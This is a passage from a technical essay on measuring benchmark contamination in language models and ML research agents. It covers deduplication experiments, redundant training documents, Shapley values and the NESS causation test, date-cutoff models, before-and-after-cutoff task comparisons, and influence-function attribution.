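After the researchers deleted every exact copy of the sequences, the new model still completed 40% of them word for word. Including completions with up to 10 wrong tokens raised this to 61%. Three other models, with 304 million to 2.8 billion parameters, completed 40% to 48% after exact deletion.

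### Why the deleted text came back

Liu and colleagues picked six of the surviving sequences at random and searched the training data for similar text. They found close matches for all six.

Some of the remaining pages were near-duplicates. One sequence quoted the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, and other pages quoted the same passage with a lower-case letter or a stray space, differences that keep an exact filter from removing them. Others had only short stretches of text in common. One website produced thousands of pages from a template that begins "A selection of articles related to" and then repeats the topic every few words. The topic interrupts the shared wording before it reaches 20 tokens, so the 20-token filter did not remove these pages either.

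The remaining cause was predictability. Most of the sequences that survived the 5-token filter were patterns that a model could continue without having memorized them, such as the alphabet or the ten times table. The researchers found no surviving sequence that required more than piecing together similar texts or continuing a recognisable pattern.

The removal effect is zero whether the model succeeds through a general ability or by recalling another copy, but these causes have very different meanings for the counterfactual definition. A model that still completes the ten times table after the deletion can count, while one that still completes the Sixth Amendment has memorized it from another page.

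One text that the new model still completed after the 5-token filter is harder to classify. The opening listed George Washington and John Adams with their terms of office, and the model continued with Thomas Jefferson and the correct dates. Nobody can work out Jefferson's dates by continuing a pattern, so the model presumably learned them from pages that gave the same facts in a different form. A winning Kaggle idea could survive a text filter in the same way, because a blog post can explain it without sharing five consecutive tokens with the winner's notebook.

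### Chance in the retraining

The removal effect of exact deletion is probably smaller than the 60 points measured against the original model. That model completed every sequence in the test because the researchers chose sequences it had completed, and a second model trained on the same full data would probably have missed some. They didn't train one, but they trained five models on the data without the exact copies, and the second of these completed only 82% of the sequences that the first had completed. If a second model trained on the full data had also missed 18%, the removal effect would be about 42 points.

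Each of the five models completed between 39.6% and 43.6% of the sequences, but often different ones, and all five completed only 22.6%. A single retraining can therefore give a good estimate of the average effect over thousands of items but a poor estimate for any one of them. If an agent lost its medal in one Kaggle contest after one retraining, the evaluator would need more training runs to know whether the missing notebooks were the reason.

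One of the ten experiments in *Train Once, Answer All* was a version of the exact-deletion test. The researchers selected 1,000 sequences that an existing OLMo model had memorized and replaced every training sequence containing one of them with other text from the same source. They also checked whether the material for the other nine experiments put any of the deleted text back. The new model still completed 74.4% of the sequences according to the main text, although the supplement gives only "above 60%".

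Both figures are higher than the 40% that Liu and colleagues found. Many of the memorized texts were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist in many slightly different versions, and the training data were about six times larger, which leaves more room for near-copies. The researchers call their experiment a conceptual replication. It supports the finding that a model can often still reproduce a text after its exact copies are removed. But they didn't try the broader filters, so it doesn't test how far the rate falls when near-copies are removed too.

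Neither percentage applies directly to ML research. Few Kaggle notebooks have as many copies as a software licence, so removing them would matter more. But reciting 25 tokens requires the exact wording, while an agent may need only the idea, which many more documents can supply.

### Two notebooks that are each enough

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose two public notebooks, A and B, each explain the trick that wins a Kaggle contest. An agent wins a medal in 90% of attempts if its model trained on one or both notebooks, and in 10% if it trained on neither.

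Removing either notebook, A or B, from the full data leaves the medal rate at 90%, because the other is still there. Removing both lowers the rate by 80 points. An evaluator who removed only one at a time would see no effect and might conclude that the agent didn't need them.

Removing a single notebook may also have had no effect because the agent is good enough to find the trick by itself. Removing both notebooks can distinguish between the two explanations, provided there isn't a third source. If the success rate stays at 90%, the agent didn't need either notebook, and if it falls to 10%, the agent needed one of them but either was enough.

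The effect of injecting a document depends on what the model has already learned. Adding A to data that contain neither notebook raises the medal rate by 80 points, and adding B afterwards raises it no further. An experimenter who injects a solution into a clean model may therefore find a large effect, even though removing the same document from real training data would change nothing.

The Shapley value is a compromise between these measurements. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. To calculate it here, we add the documents one at a time, in every possible order, and average the gain that each one brings:

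- In the order A, B, notebook A brings 80 points and B brings none.
- In the order B, A, notebook B brings 80 points and A brings none.

Each notebook's average is 40 points, and the two values add up to the 80 points that the notebooks are worth together.

Unlike single removals, the Shapley value gives redundant documents a share of the credit, but it doesn't predict what would happen if someone deleted one of them. In this example the medal rate is always either 10% or 90%, so no training run would show a change of 40 points.

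The Shapley value also doesn't separate answers from ordinary teaching. Suppose there is only one notebook, and the agent can use it only if its model has also trained on programming guides. The medal rate is 90% with both and 10% otherwise. Removing either one lowers the rate by 80 points, so the single removals now add up to twice the total effect. The Shapley value is again 40 points each. The guides get the same credit as the second notebook did in the earlier example, though few people would call an agent contaminated for having learned to program.

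### A contest with dozens of public solutions

The problem grows with the number of copies. Take k notebooks that are each enough, and train many models on random halves of the data, so that each notebook has an even chance of being in any model's training set. Models whose half contains notebook A always have a medal rate of 90%. The other models fall to 10% only if all the remaining k − 1 notebooks are missing too, which happens with probability 0.5^(k−1). The measured effect of A is therefore

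effect of one copy = 0.8 × 0.5^(k−1)

The table compares this with the other measures, in percentage points:

| Notebooks that are each enough | Remove one from the full data | Remove all | Shapley value of each | Effect of each in random halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 0 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 0 | 80 | 27 | 20 |
| 5 | 0 | 80 | 16 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 80 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 45 | 0 | 80 | 1.8 | 0.000000000005 |

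The number of notebooks in the last row is plausible, since the 1,350 public solutions that Brilliantov and colleagues collected come to 45 per contest. But most of a contest's notebooks are not interchangeable. Perhaps 5 of the 45 contain the decisive idea and the rest are ordinary first attempts. Each of the five would then have a measured effect of only 5 points, even though together they account for 80 of the agent's 90 points. With 400 models and one attempt per model, the 95% margin of error would be about 6 points, so an evaluator could easily conclude that no notebook had mattered.

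Redundant documents are easier to detect when each model trains on a smaller subset, because the other copies are missing more often. If each model trains on a quarter of the documents, as in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the effect of each of the five notebooks rises to 25 points. This assumes that models trained on so little data can still use the notebooks.

Calculating Shapley values directly is impractical for a real contest because there are about 35 trillion ways to include or leave out 45 notebooks, and each would need its own model. Researchers can estimate the values from a sample of these combinations, but a value of 1.8 points per notebook would still be very hard to distinguish from chance.

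### The same problem in law

Courts have long dealt with overdetermination, because they must decide whether a defendant's act caused a harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the dominant test in English and American law is the but-for test, under which a court considers whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. The test is attractive because it shows whether the act made any difference. The counterfactual definition of contamination applies the same test to documents instead of acts.

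The test gives the wrong answer when two people separately light fires that are each large enough to burn down a house. Either person can truthfully say that the house would have burned anyway, so the test clears them both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts instead hold each person liable when both are culpable and each act was sufficient for the harm. They usually also hold a person liable when the other sufficient cause was a natural event.

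One solution is the NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* credits the test to a 1985 article by the legal scholar Richard Wright, who built on work by H. L. A. Hart, Tony Honoré and John Mackie. Fumerton and Kress (2001) reviewed the test's first decade and a half and judged that no critic had undermined its central idea.

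For the house, one sufficient set is the first fire, dry timber, oxygen and the absence of anyone to put the fire out. The set doesn't include the second fire, so without the first, the remaining conditions would not burn the house down. The first fire is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning, so is the second.

Training documents rarely guarantee success, so the test needs some adjustment for models. A reasonable version is that document A contributed to a success if there is some part S of the training data for which

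P(success | trained on S plus A) is high, and P(success | trained on S) is low

Let S be all the training data except the two notebooks, A and B. Adding A to S raises the medal rate from 10% to 90%, so A passes the test, and so does B.

This version also handles cases in which no single copy is enough, as with the leaked MATH problems. In a simplified case, a model has three copies of a solution in its training data and needs any two to remember it. Removing one copy has no effect because two remain, and adding one copy to clean data has no effect because one is too few. Each copy still passes the NESS test, because adding it to one other copy gives the model the two it needs. Courts impose liability in similar cases, where there are three or more contributing acts and any two would have been enough.

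Pre-emption, in which one sufficient cause acts before another can, also occurs. If someone shoots a man who has just drunk a fatal dose of slow poison, the shooter is liable for the death and the poisoner is not. Similarly, an agent might write code containing a spelling mistake found only in notebook A. The mistake would be good evidence that the agent had used A and not B, but the removal effect of A would still be zero, because the agent would have used B if A had been missing. The definition of contamination depends on whether the success would disappear, so it does not take into account that this success came from A.

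The NESS test fixes redundancy but is very easy to pass. A Python manual passes if S contains the winning notebook but nothing else about Python, and many textbooks would pass too. The law has the same difficulty because a harm has countless factual causes, so it adds a second requirement, proximate cause, to decide which of them count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the usual accounts of proximate cause as platitudes, and lawyers disagree about whether it is a matter of fact or of policy. A definition of contamination needs a similar second requirement, because neither the but-for test nor the NESS test separates documents that supplied an answer from documents that taught a skill.

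### Removing whole groups of documents

The most practical remedy for redundancy is to apply the but-for test to the whole group of documents that could replace one another. In the example, this means removing A and B together. The test then gives a single number with a clear meaning, and the evaluator doesn't need to know which notebook the model learned from.

But someone has to decide which documents belong to the group, and the wider the group is, the more ordinary teaching material is removed with it. The table uses invented medal rates to illustrate how this might look for a contest won by pseudo-labelling, which is training on a model's own predictions. The last column gives the average rate for sibling tasks, which here are other contests that need the same skills but whose solutions are not in the first two removal sets.

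| Removed from the training data | Medal rate in this contest | Medal rate in sibling contests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 60% |
| The winner's notebook | 90% | 60% |
| Every notebook and post about the contest | 35% | 58% |
| Those, plus every text that explains pseudo-labelling | 20% | 45% |
| Those, plus every text about training image classifiers | 2% | 2% |

Removing everything about the contest lowers the agent's score by 55 points there and only 2 points elsewhere, so most of the loss was specific to this contest. Also removing the explanations of pseudo-labelling lowers the score by a further 15 points in the contest and 13 in its sibling contests, but by then the removed group includes general teaching material. Any agent would fail after the removal in the last row, as it would without the texts about gradient boosting, so a large removal effect is evidence of contamination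 only if the group is reasonably narrow.

Even the middle group may be too broad. Many beginners learn data science from notebooks for Kaggle's *Titanic* competition, some of which amount to introductory textbooks with code. Removing them all would take out a lot of general instruction along with the solutions, and the sibling contests would help show how much instruction was lost.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues illustrates how quickly a group can grow when an automatic rule defines it. Tightening the filter from 10 shared tokens to 5 reduced the surviving completions from 2.6% to 1.1%, but it also deleted another 29% of the training data, so part of the fall could have come from the new model being weaker in general. The problem would be worse for code, because the line that loads a standard Python library is only a few tokens long and appears in almost every notebook. A 5-token filter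 built from one winning solution could delete much of the machine learning code on the web.

Text overlap can also make the group too narrow. In separate experiments, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on altered versions of a text that the models had not seen. The versions shared no long run of tokens with the original, but several models could then complete the original almost perfectly, and larger models generally did better. A frontier model may therefore be able to reassemble a solution from fragments that a small model couldn't use, and the removal set that worked for the small model would be too small for the frontier model.

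Grouping documents by subject matter fits the question better than grouping them by shared words. For the Kaggle contest, the group could be every document that discusses the contest or describes a solution, in any wording. A person or a language model would have to apply the rule, and some cases would be debatable. An article that uses the contest as its worked example probably belongs in the group, but a general article on pseudo-labelling that mentions the contest in one sentence probably doesn't. Researchers who try to make a model forget a single algorithm face the same kind of decision.

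The choice of which documents to remove also lets an interested party influence the result. A developer who wants to report little contamination can remove only the winner's notebook and truthfully report an effect of zero, while a critic can remove everything about image classifiers and truthfully report an effect of 88 points. Fixing the group before retraining would prevent either of them from choosing it to suit the result, and publishing the medal rates for several groups of increasing size would show readers at what size the rate starts to fall.

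Each additional group requires training another model, and preferably several. Retraining the 1.6-billion-parameter model once took about eight days on a single H100, a graphics processor used for AI, so the five repeated runs for one filter took about 40 days of processor time. That is a small expense for a research group, but producing the table above for a frontier model would require retraining it four times.

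## Removing everything written after a date

Choosing a removal set by wording or subject means deciding which documents could stand in for one another. A date avoids most of those decisions. If a model trains only on text from before a Kaggle contest opened, its data can't include the winner's notebook, the blog posts that retell it or the later programs that reuse its code. Redundancy stops being a problem, because every copy of a solution is newer than the solution. (The cut has to fall before the contest opens, since entrants share notebooks while it is running.)

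The drawback is that the cut also removes everything else written since. For a contest from 2014, that includes all material on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and on many of the software libraries an agent would use. A model trained on what remains might fail to win a medal for reasons unrelated to the notebook.

Results on older contests can help separate the effect of losing documents about a contest from the effect of losing later knowledge in general. Suppose a developer trains one model on everything and another only on text from before a contest that opened in mid-2021. The medal rate in that contest is 60% for the first model and 25% for the second, a drop of 35 points. In similar contests that ended earlier, whose solutions are in both models' training data, the rate drops by 20 points, from 60% to 40%. This smaller drop comes from losing later knowledge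 in general. If that loss also accounts for 20 points of the drop in the 2021 contest, the other 15 points depended on documents about the contest itself. That estimate would be too high if newer methods helped more in the 2021 contest than in the older ones.

### Twelve models with yearly cutoffs

Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, trained a separate 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. They trained each model on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, which they sorted by the year a web crawler copied them. A page copied in 2015 may have been written in the 1990s, but not in 2016.

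Fine-tuning could have reintroduced later knowledge, because the usual instruction data come from people who know what happened next or models trained on later text. The researchers therefore used a current model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to turn each year's pages into about 60,000 questions and answers. A script rejected any pair containing words that weren't on the source page, apart from a fixed list of connecting words.

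On seven standard benchmarks, the 2013 model averaged 39.4% and the 2024 model 41.8%. SmolLM-1.7B-Instruct, a slightly larger ordinary model, averaged 41.1%, and four other ordinary models of similar size averaged between 36.6% and 38.6%. Much of the dated models' performance relative to the ordinary ones comes from one instruction-following test, on which the 2024 model scored 35.3% and every ordinary model scored below 18%. Without that test, the 2024 model averages 42.9% and SmolLM 45.4%.

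Eleven more years of web text therefore made little difference to these scores, but the tests mostly cover common sense and school science. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, the dated models did no better than guessing. They could not attempt a Kaggle contest, so we cannot infer from the small difference how much worse a capable agent would do without the later text.

Yan and colleagues tested for leaks by measuring perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly. The trend in perplexity reversed at each model's cutoff, as expected if its training data included nothing written later.

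They also used the series to compare results on the same tasks with and without later text. The models labelled 61,290 news headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. When the model's data ended the year before the headline, a label one standard deviation higher was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model labelled all the headlines, the figure was 0.330. About a seventh of the 2024 model's predictive strength therefore depended on training with later data.

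Some of that seventh may come from the model remembering what happened to the companies. Yan and colleagues doubt that better data explain it, since every model trained on about the same amount. But the 2024 model scored slightly higher on the general benchmarks, so it may have understood the later headlines better without remembering any outcome.

### A model from 1913

A much earlier cutoff removes far more. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on English text from 1700 to 1913. The corpus contains 54 billion tokens, nearly 98% of them from digitised books in Harvard's library, and training made about 2.6 passes through it. The table compares TypewriterLM with two other historical models and two ordinary ones on ARC-Easy (school science) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of an everyday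 scene).

| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 65.9% |

TypewriterLM scores below GPT-2 XL, an ordinary model from 2019 with about a fifth as many parameters. Part of the gap comes from the language of the test. Luo and colleagues had a model rewrite HellaSwag scenes about timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, in the prose of around 1800. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while GPT-2 XL's fell from 48.2% to 41.2%. The gap shrank from 12 points to about 1, although both versions were meant to test the same skill.

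An early cutoff can lower a score just by making the task's wording unfamiliar. The same could happen to a Kaggle agent whose training data ended before functions in its software libraries were renamed.

### Leaks across the cutoff

Libraries add stamps and catalogue numbers to old books, and scanning adds notices. Luo and colleagues mention an earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that still wrote "Digitized by Google". They removed as much of this added text as they could find and then tested TypewriterLM on 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025.

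One test measured how improbable a description of each event, together with its year, was under each model. This improbability rose around the cutoffs of TypewriterLM and other historical models, while Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, showed no such rise.

In the other test, they took 1,744 events that a modern model could identify and asked the models what each one was and when it happened. A fine-tuned TypewriterLM gave the right year and some correct further detail for 6.2% of the events up to 1913, and for one of the 1,168 later events (0.1%). The model could have trained on a good deal of later text and still scored this low on later events, because it recalled only about one in sixteen of the events it was supposed to know.

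Talkie, the 13-billion-parameter model in the table, shows how such a test can miss a leak. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens with a 1930 cutoff. It recalled 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and, by the same strict standard, none of the 1,025 after it. Yet Luo and colleagues report that it correctly named the US president of 1936. Franklin Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, so a lucky guess is possible, but Luo and colleagues count the answer as a leak.

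Two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, were traced to long-running periodicals. The library's catalogue dated each volume by the year its series began, so later volumes passed the filter. Code has the same problem. A repository created in 2019 may contain a winning solution that its owner added in 2022, and a filter that uses the creation date would keep it.

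### Tasks from before and after an existing model's cutoff

Evaluators who can't train a dated model often keep the model fixed and vary the tasks. They compare its success on tasks published before its knowledge cutoff with its success on later ones:

before-and-after gap = success rate on earlier tasks − success rate on later tasks

The gap in scores between the earlier and later tasks equals the effect of removing the earlier tasks' documents only if the model would have scored equally well on both without those documents in its training data.

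In *InquiTree*, Cui (2026) used 30 neuroscience papers to compare models' performance on work published before and after their training cutoffs. An agent received a paper's general topic, chose subtopics, proposed studies and read the results, with hints when it strayed from the paper's line of inquiry. A language model then judged how many of the paper's conclusions the agent had reached. Of the five models, all except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after their cutoffs. Cui interprets this as a sign that part of the models' apparent competence is memory.

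Thirty papers are too few to support that firmly. The models' average scores for conclusions ranged from 0.16 to 0.30. If 15 papers fall on each side of the cutoff and scores vary between papers with a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% margin of error on the gap between the two groups' average scores is about 0.11, more than a third of the best model's score. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all worked on the same papers. If the later papers happened to be harder, all the models would tend to do worse on them.

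*Reconstruction* (Chen, Fei and colleagues, 2026) is much larger, covering 643 papers. Seven models received the titles and abstracts of the earlier works each paper cited, and each model proposed five hypotheses per paper. Other models then judged whether each hypothesis matched the paper's actual idea. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, matched the idea with 13.3% of its hypotheses, averaged across six fields.

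The researchers split the papers at 22 March 2026, the latest cutoff among the seven models, which left 407 earlier papers and 236 later ones. The models did better on the earlier papers by 2.7 percentage points on average. In machine learning, five of the seven did worse on them:

| Model | Gap in all six fields | Gap in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.3 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | +3.6 | +0.4 |
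| Kimi K3 | +2.2 | +2.8 |
| GLM 5.2 | +2.6 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +2.0 | −0.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +2.4 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | +2.8 | −2.5 |

The machine learning column is based on 85 earlier papers and 35 later ones. Judging by how much the scores varied between papers, a gap between sets of that size has a margin of error of roughly 4 points, which is larger than any gap in the column. The result is compatible with either no effect of memory in machine learning or a small one.

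### An older model as a control

Gemini's results suggest that memory doesn't explain much of the overall gap. Its training cutoff is January 2025, so only 33 of the 643 papers could have been in its training data, yet it still did 2.0 points better on papers from before the March 2026 split than on later ones. Kimi, which could have trained on all 407 earlier papers, had a gap of 2.2 points.

In chemistry, none of the papers was public by Gemini's cutoff, but Gemini scored about 6 points higher on the earlier ones. Google released that version of Gemini in February 2026, and 102 of the 105 chemistry papers first appeared in 2026, so later stages of training probably didn't include them either. The earlier chemistry papers must have been easier in some way, perhaps because their reference lists revealed more.

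An evaluator can use such a model as a control by subtracting its gap from the newer model's. For Kimi and Gemini, the difference is 0.2 points. The subtraction assumes that a change in difficulty affects both models equally. Chen and colleagues warn against reading the gaps as a measure of memorization, because the two sets contain different papers from a different mix of fields.

Memory may also have helped more in *InquiTree* than in *Reconstruction*. *InquiTree*'s pool includes papers from 2022 and 2023, which other researchers had discussed for a year or more before the models' cutoffs. Of the 407 earlier papers in *Reconstruction*, 262 came out in the last 12 weeks before the split, so few copies or summaries of them can have reached any training data. An *InquiTree* agent that remembers a neuroscience paper can also use that memory twice, to choose subtopics and to state the conclusions,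 while a model in *Reconstruction* is given the paper's reading list and makes a single guess.

### Uncertain dates and ideas that came earlier

Companies don't always publish their models' cutoffs. Chen and colleagues estimated the cutoffs of four of their seven models by counting back 116 days from each model's release, the shortest gap between cutoff and release among the three models with known cutoffs. These estimates are probably late, which makes it less likely that a paper they counted as new was in the training data. Cui lists 1 September 2025 as the cutoff for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which came out that same month. That would leave less than a month for the remaining training and testing, so the true cutoff is probably earlier, and some of the papers that Cui counted as seen may have been new to the model.

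Most of the idea in a paper published after the cutoff can still come from earlier work. Given only the reference lists of the 236 later papers, the seven models had average match rates between 4.3% and 11.3%. This suggests that models can sometimes infer a new idea from older literature, but that literature may also have nearly stated the idea already. Similarly, a new Kaggle contest can repeat last year's with new data. An agent that wins it by reusing last year's solution has succeeded on a post-cutoff task, but it would not have won if the old notebooks had been left out of its training data.

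### How ResearchGym chose its tasks

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) used dates to choose tasks for *ResearchGym*, a benchmark of ML research. They started with 1,387 papers that four leading conferences had singled out in 2025, reasoning that most had probably appeared after the training cutoffs of widely used models. They used GPT-5 to extract each paper's practical details, then filtered out papers without public code and data or with heavy hardware needs. They picked five of the remaining 90 by hand.

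For each paper, the researchers kept the data, the scoring program and the older methods used for comparison, but deleted the paper's own method. The agent has to invent a method that is better than the older ones. It may search the web, but only for pages from before October 2024, and the researchers blocked 160 addresses connected with the papers.

An agent running on GPT-5 beat the older methods in 1 of 15 attempts, and that attempt also beat the paper's own result. Garikaparthi and colleagues then told the agent the central idea of each withheld method, which resembles giving it a perfect memory of the idea without the code. With this help, it averaged 53% of the papers' own results over the five tasks, compared with 39% for ordinary attempts and 76% for the best of three. They concluded that carrying out an idea was a bigger obstacle than finding one. For an agent this limited, leaving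 out documents that describe the idea may make little difference, but a more capable agent could gain much more from remembering it.

A date also stops protecting a benchmark once newer models have later training cutoffs. Chen and colleagues put the cutoff of Claude Opus 4.8 at the end of January 2026, by which time all five papers had been public for months, so every task in ResearchGym falls before that model's cutoff.

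## Influence functions: estimating which documents an answer depends on

Researchers have to train another model to measure the effect of removing a set of documents, whether they choose the set by wording, subject or date. Training data attribution methods try to estimate how much each training document contributed to an output, and some need only the existing model. The best known of these is the influence function, which statisticians have used since the 1970s. It estimates how an output would change if one training example had counted for slightly more or less.

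### Giving one example slightly more weight

Training searches for the parameters θ (the model's adjustable numbers) that give the lowest average loss over N examples. To study one example x, we add its loss again with a small weight ε:

total loss = average loss over all N examples + ε × loss on x

Setting ε to 0 gives the original model, setting it to 1/N adds a second copy of x, and setting it to −1/N removes x. The influence function measures how fast the best θ changes as ε moves away from 0. We estimate the effect of adding or removing x by treating that rate as constant.

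The simplest case is a model with a single parameter. Let the examples be 2, 4 and 12, and let the loss on each be half the squared distance from θ. The average loss is lowest at the mean, which is 6. With extra weight ε on the 12, the best θ is

θ(ε) = (6 + 12ε) / (1 + ε)

Near ε = 0, this rises by 6 for each unit of ε. Removing the 12 means setting ε to −1/3, so the estimated change is 6 × (−1/3) = −2. But the mean of 2 and 4 is 3, so the true change is −3. The estimate falls short because it uses the rate of change at ε = 0, while the mean falls faster as the 12's weight shrinks and the other numbers make up more of the total.

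For a mean, the estimate equals the true change multiplied by the share of the data that remains, which is two thirds here. If one number were removed from a million, the error would be negligible.

The same steps work for a model with many parameters. At the lowest point of the total loss, its gradient (the list of its slopes, one for each parameter) is zero. If extra weight ε on x moves the parameters by a small amount δ, then

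H δ + ε ∇L(x) ≈ 0, so δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

where ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss on x. H is the Hessian, a table that describes how the slopes of the average loss change as the parameters move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, gives a large movement in directions where the loss is nearly flat and a small one where the other examples hold the parameters in place. In the example with three numbers, the gradient for 12 is 6 − 12 = −6 and H is 1, so the formula again gives −2.

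An output f changes with the parameters, so the estimate for f is

change in f ≈ −ε ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

For a language model, f is usually the log probability of a text that the model wrote. A document then has a large positive influence if training on it moves the parameters in a direction that makes this text more probable.

### Making the calculation possible for a language model

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it has 49 billion billion entries, which makes it far too large to store, let alone invert.

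In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) approximated the Hessian using EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats each layer of the network separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian still has a trillion entries. EK-FAC builds this part from two tables of a million entries each, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other describing how the gradients at its outputs vary together.

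From these tables, EK-FAC finds a million directions in which the layer's weights can move, and uses sampled gradients to measure the curvature of the loss along each one. To apply the inverse Hessian to a gradient, the program splits the gradient into components along these directions and divides each component by the curvature there. It first adds a small constant, the damping term, to every curvature so that it never divides by a number close to zero.

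With this method, Grosse and colleagues studied models of up to 52 billion parameters, although they left the attention layers, which move information between tokens, out of the calculation. They still had to calculate a gradient for every training document they wanted to score. Doing this for the whole training set would take about as much computation as pretraining, so they calculated each document's gradient once and compared it with many model outputs.

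They also tried a method that needs less computation, scoring only the 10,000 documents that shared the most distinctive words with the output. Like a search for overlapping n-grams, this method can miss a document that contains the right idea in different words. This is a serious drawback for large models, because the most influential documents for the 52-billion-parameter model often resembled the output in theme, while those for an 810-million-parameter model mostly just shared words with it.

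An influence of 1 means that one more copy of the document would multiply the probability of the whole output by about 2.7. In the eight cases that Grosse and colleagues plotted, no document's influence reached 1, and few exceeded 0.1. They concluded that the outputs they examined depended on many documents rather than a handful.

### Ruis's comparison of facts and reasoning

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) uses EK-FAC to investigate whether language models solve simple mathematics problems by recalling the answers. If they do, documents containing those answers should be among the most influential, as one would expect for factual questions. If the models have learned a method, documents that demonstrate it should rank highly instead.

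The researchers studied two models from Cohere's Command R series, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. They sampled 5 million documents from this data, taking six at random from every training batch. Each document was 512 tokens long, for a total of about 2.5 billion tokens.

Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the world's tallest mountain is, and 40 reasoning questions. For the smaller model, half the reasoning questions were two-step calculations such as (7 − 4) × 7, and half asked for the slope of a line through two points. The larger model got the same slope questions and 20 linear equations. The researchers chose kinds of reasoning problem that the model could solve at least 80% of the time. They chose the factual questions so that the model got half of them right.

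They had the model write out its answer, including any working, and estimated how much each of the 5 million documents had raised or lowered the answer's log-probability. They divided these scores by the answer's information content (the negative of its log-probability) so that long and short answers could be compared, then ranked the documents. Before reading the top-ranked documents, they divided each score by the size of the document's gradient to reduce noise.

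They then searched the top 500 documents for the answer, using keywords and a larger model, Command R+, and checked the matches by hand. They counted the answer to a reasoning question as found even if its steps were in separate documents.

| Questions | Model | Answer in the top 500 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 7 billion | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| Factual | 35 billion | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Reasoning | 7 billion | 2 of 40 (5%) |
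| Reasoning | 35 billion | 0 of 40 (0%) |

(The paper also gives 7.4% for the smaller model's reasoning questions, which does not match the two answers it reports.)

The contrast is large, but a document containing an answer can't rank highly if it isn't in the sample. For 13 of the 20 two-step calculations, Ruis and colleagues found at least one step in documents outside the top 500, so those answers were at least partly in the sample but had little influence. For the slopes and equations, they found only three such steps. The absence of slope and equation answers from the top-ranked documents is therefore weak evidence that the models weren't recalling them.

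The researchers also made a fairer comparison by counting only documents they knew contained an answer or a step. For the smaller model, 35 of 73 such documents for factual questions ranked in the top 1,000, compared with 9 of 43 for reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 15 of 17 and 4 of 7. The share was again higher for factual questions, but the difference is much smaller than in the table, and the larger model's figures are based on very few documents.

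### What the influential documents contained

The documents that did rank highly are better evidence that the models learned a method. For the slope questions, many of them explained how to calculate a slope, in mathematical notation or in code. One was a JavaScript function that finds the equation of a line from two points. Such documents appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Material from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, was about ten times as common near the top of the rankings as in the training data.

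A document's influence on one reasoning question also tended to predict its influence on others of the same type, most strongly for the larger model's slope questions. Most factual questions showed no such relationship. The pattern might have arisen simply because the reasoning questions looked alike, so the researchers wrote control questions in the same style that needed no reasoning, such as asking for the slope of a line after stating it. These mostly showed no correlation, though they found that the layout of the working explained some of the original pattern.

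A set of exercises on the order of operations shows why this comparison is useful. It ranked second for the question (5 − 3) × 12, and one of its worked solutions simplifies 2(5 − 3) to 2(2), which implies the first step of the answer. That ranking alone could mean that the model had recalled the step. But the document was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 calculations, most of which would not need that subtraction, so its influence probably came mainly from the method it demonstrates.

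An evaluator could use influence scores in the same way to compare a Kaggle notebook's effect on its own contest with its effect on others, without training hundreds of models on random subsets. (Whether relying on a method from a notebook counts as contamination is a separate question.)

The mathematics was very simple, however, and a model may rely more on particular documents for harder or less common problems. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that models can still retrieve contaminated answers that appear often enough in training.

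Later work has extended the approach more than it has retested the result. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to fine-tuning data and reports that difficult mathematics examples and easy coding examples improved reasoning in both subjects. This fits with the idea that models learn transferable methods, but it concerns a much later stage of training. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) identifies the training sentences that seem to have helped a small model learn a point of grammar, removes them and trains again. This design would be a stronger test of the original claim. Retraining takes little compute in this study because the models have only about 67 million parameters.

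### Scoring only a sample of the documents

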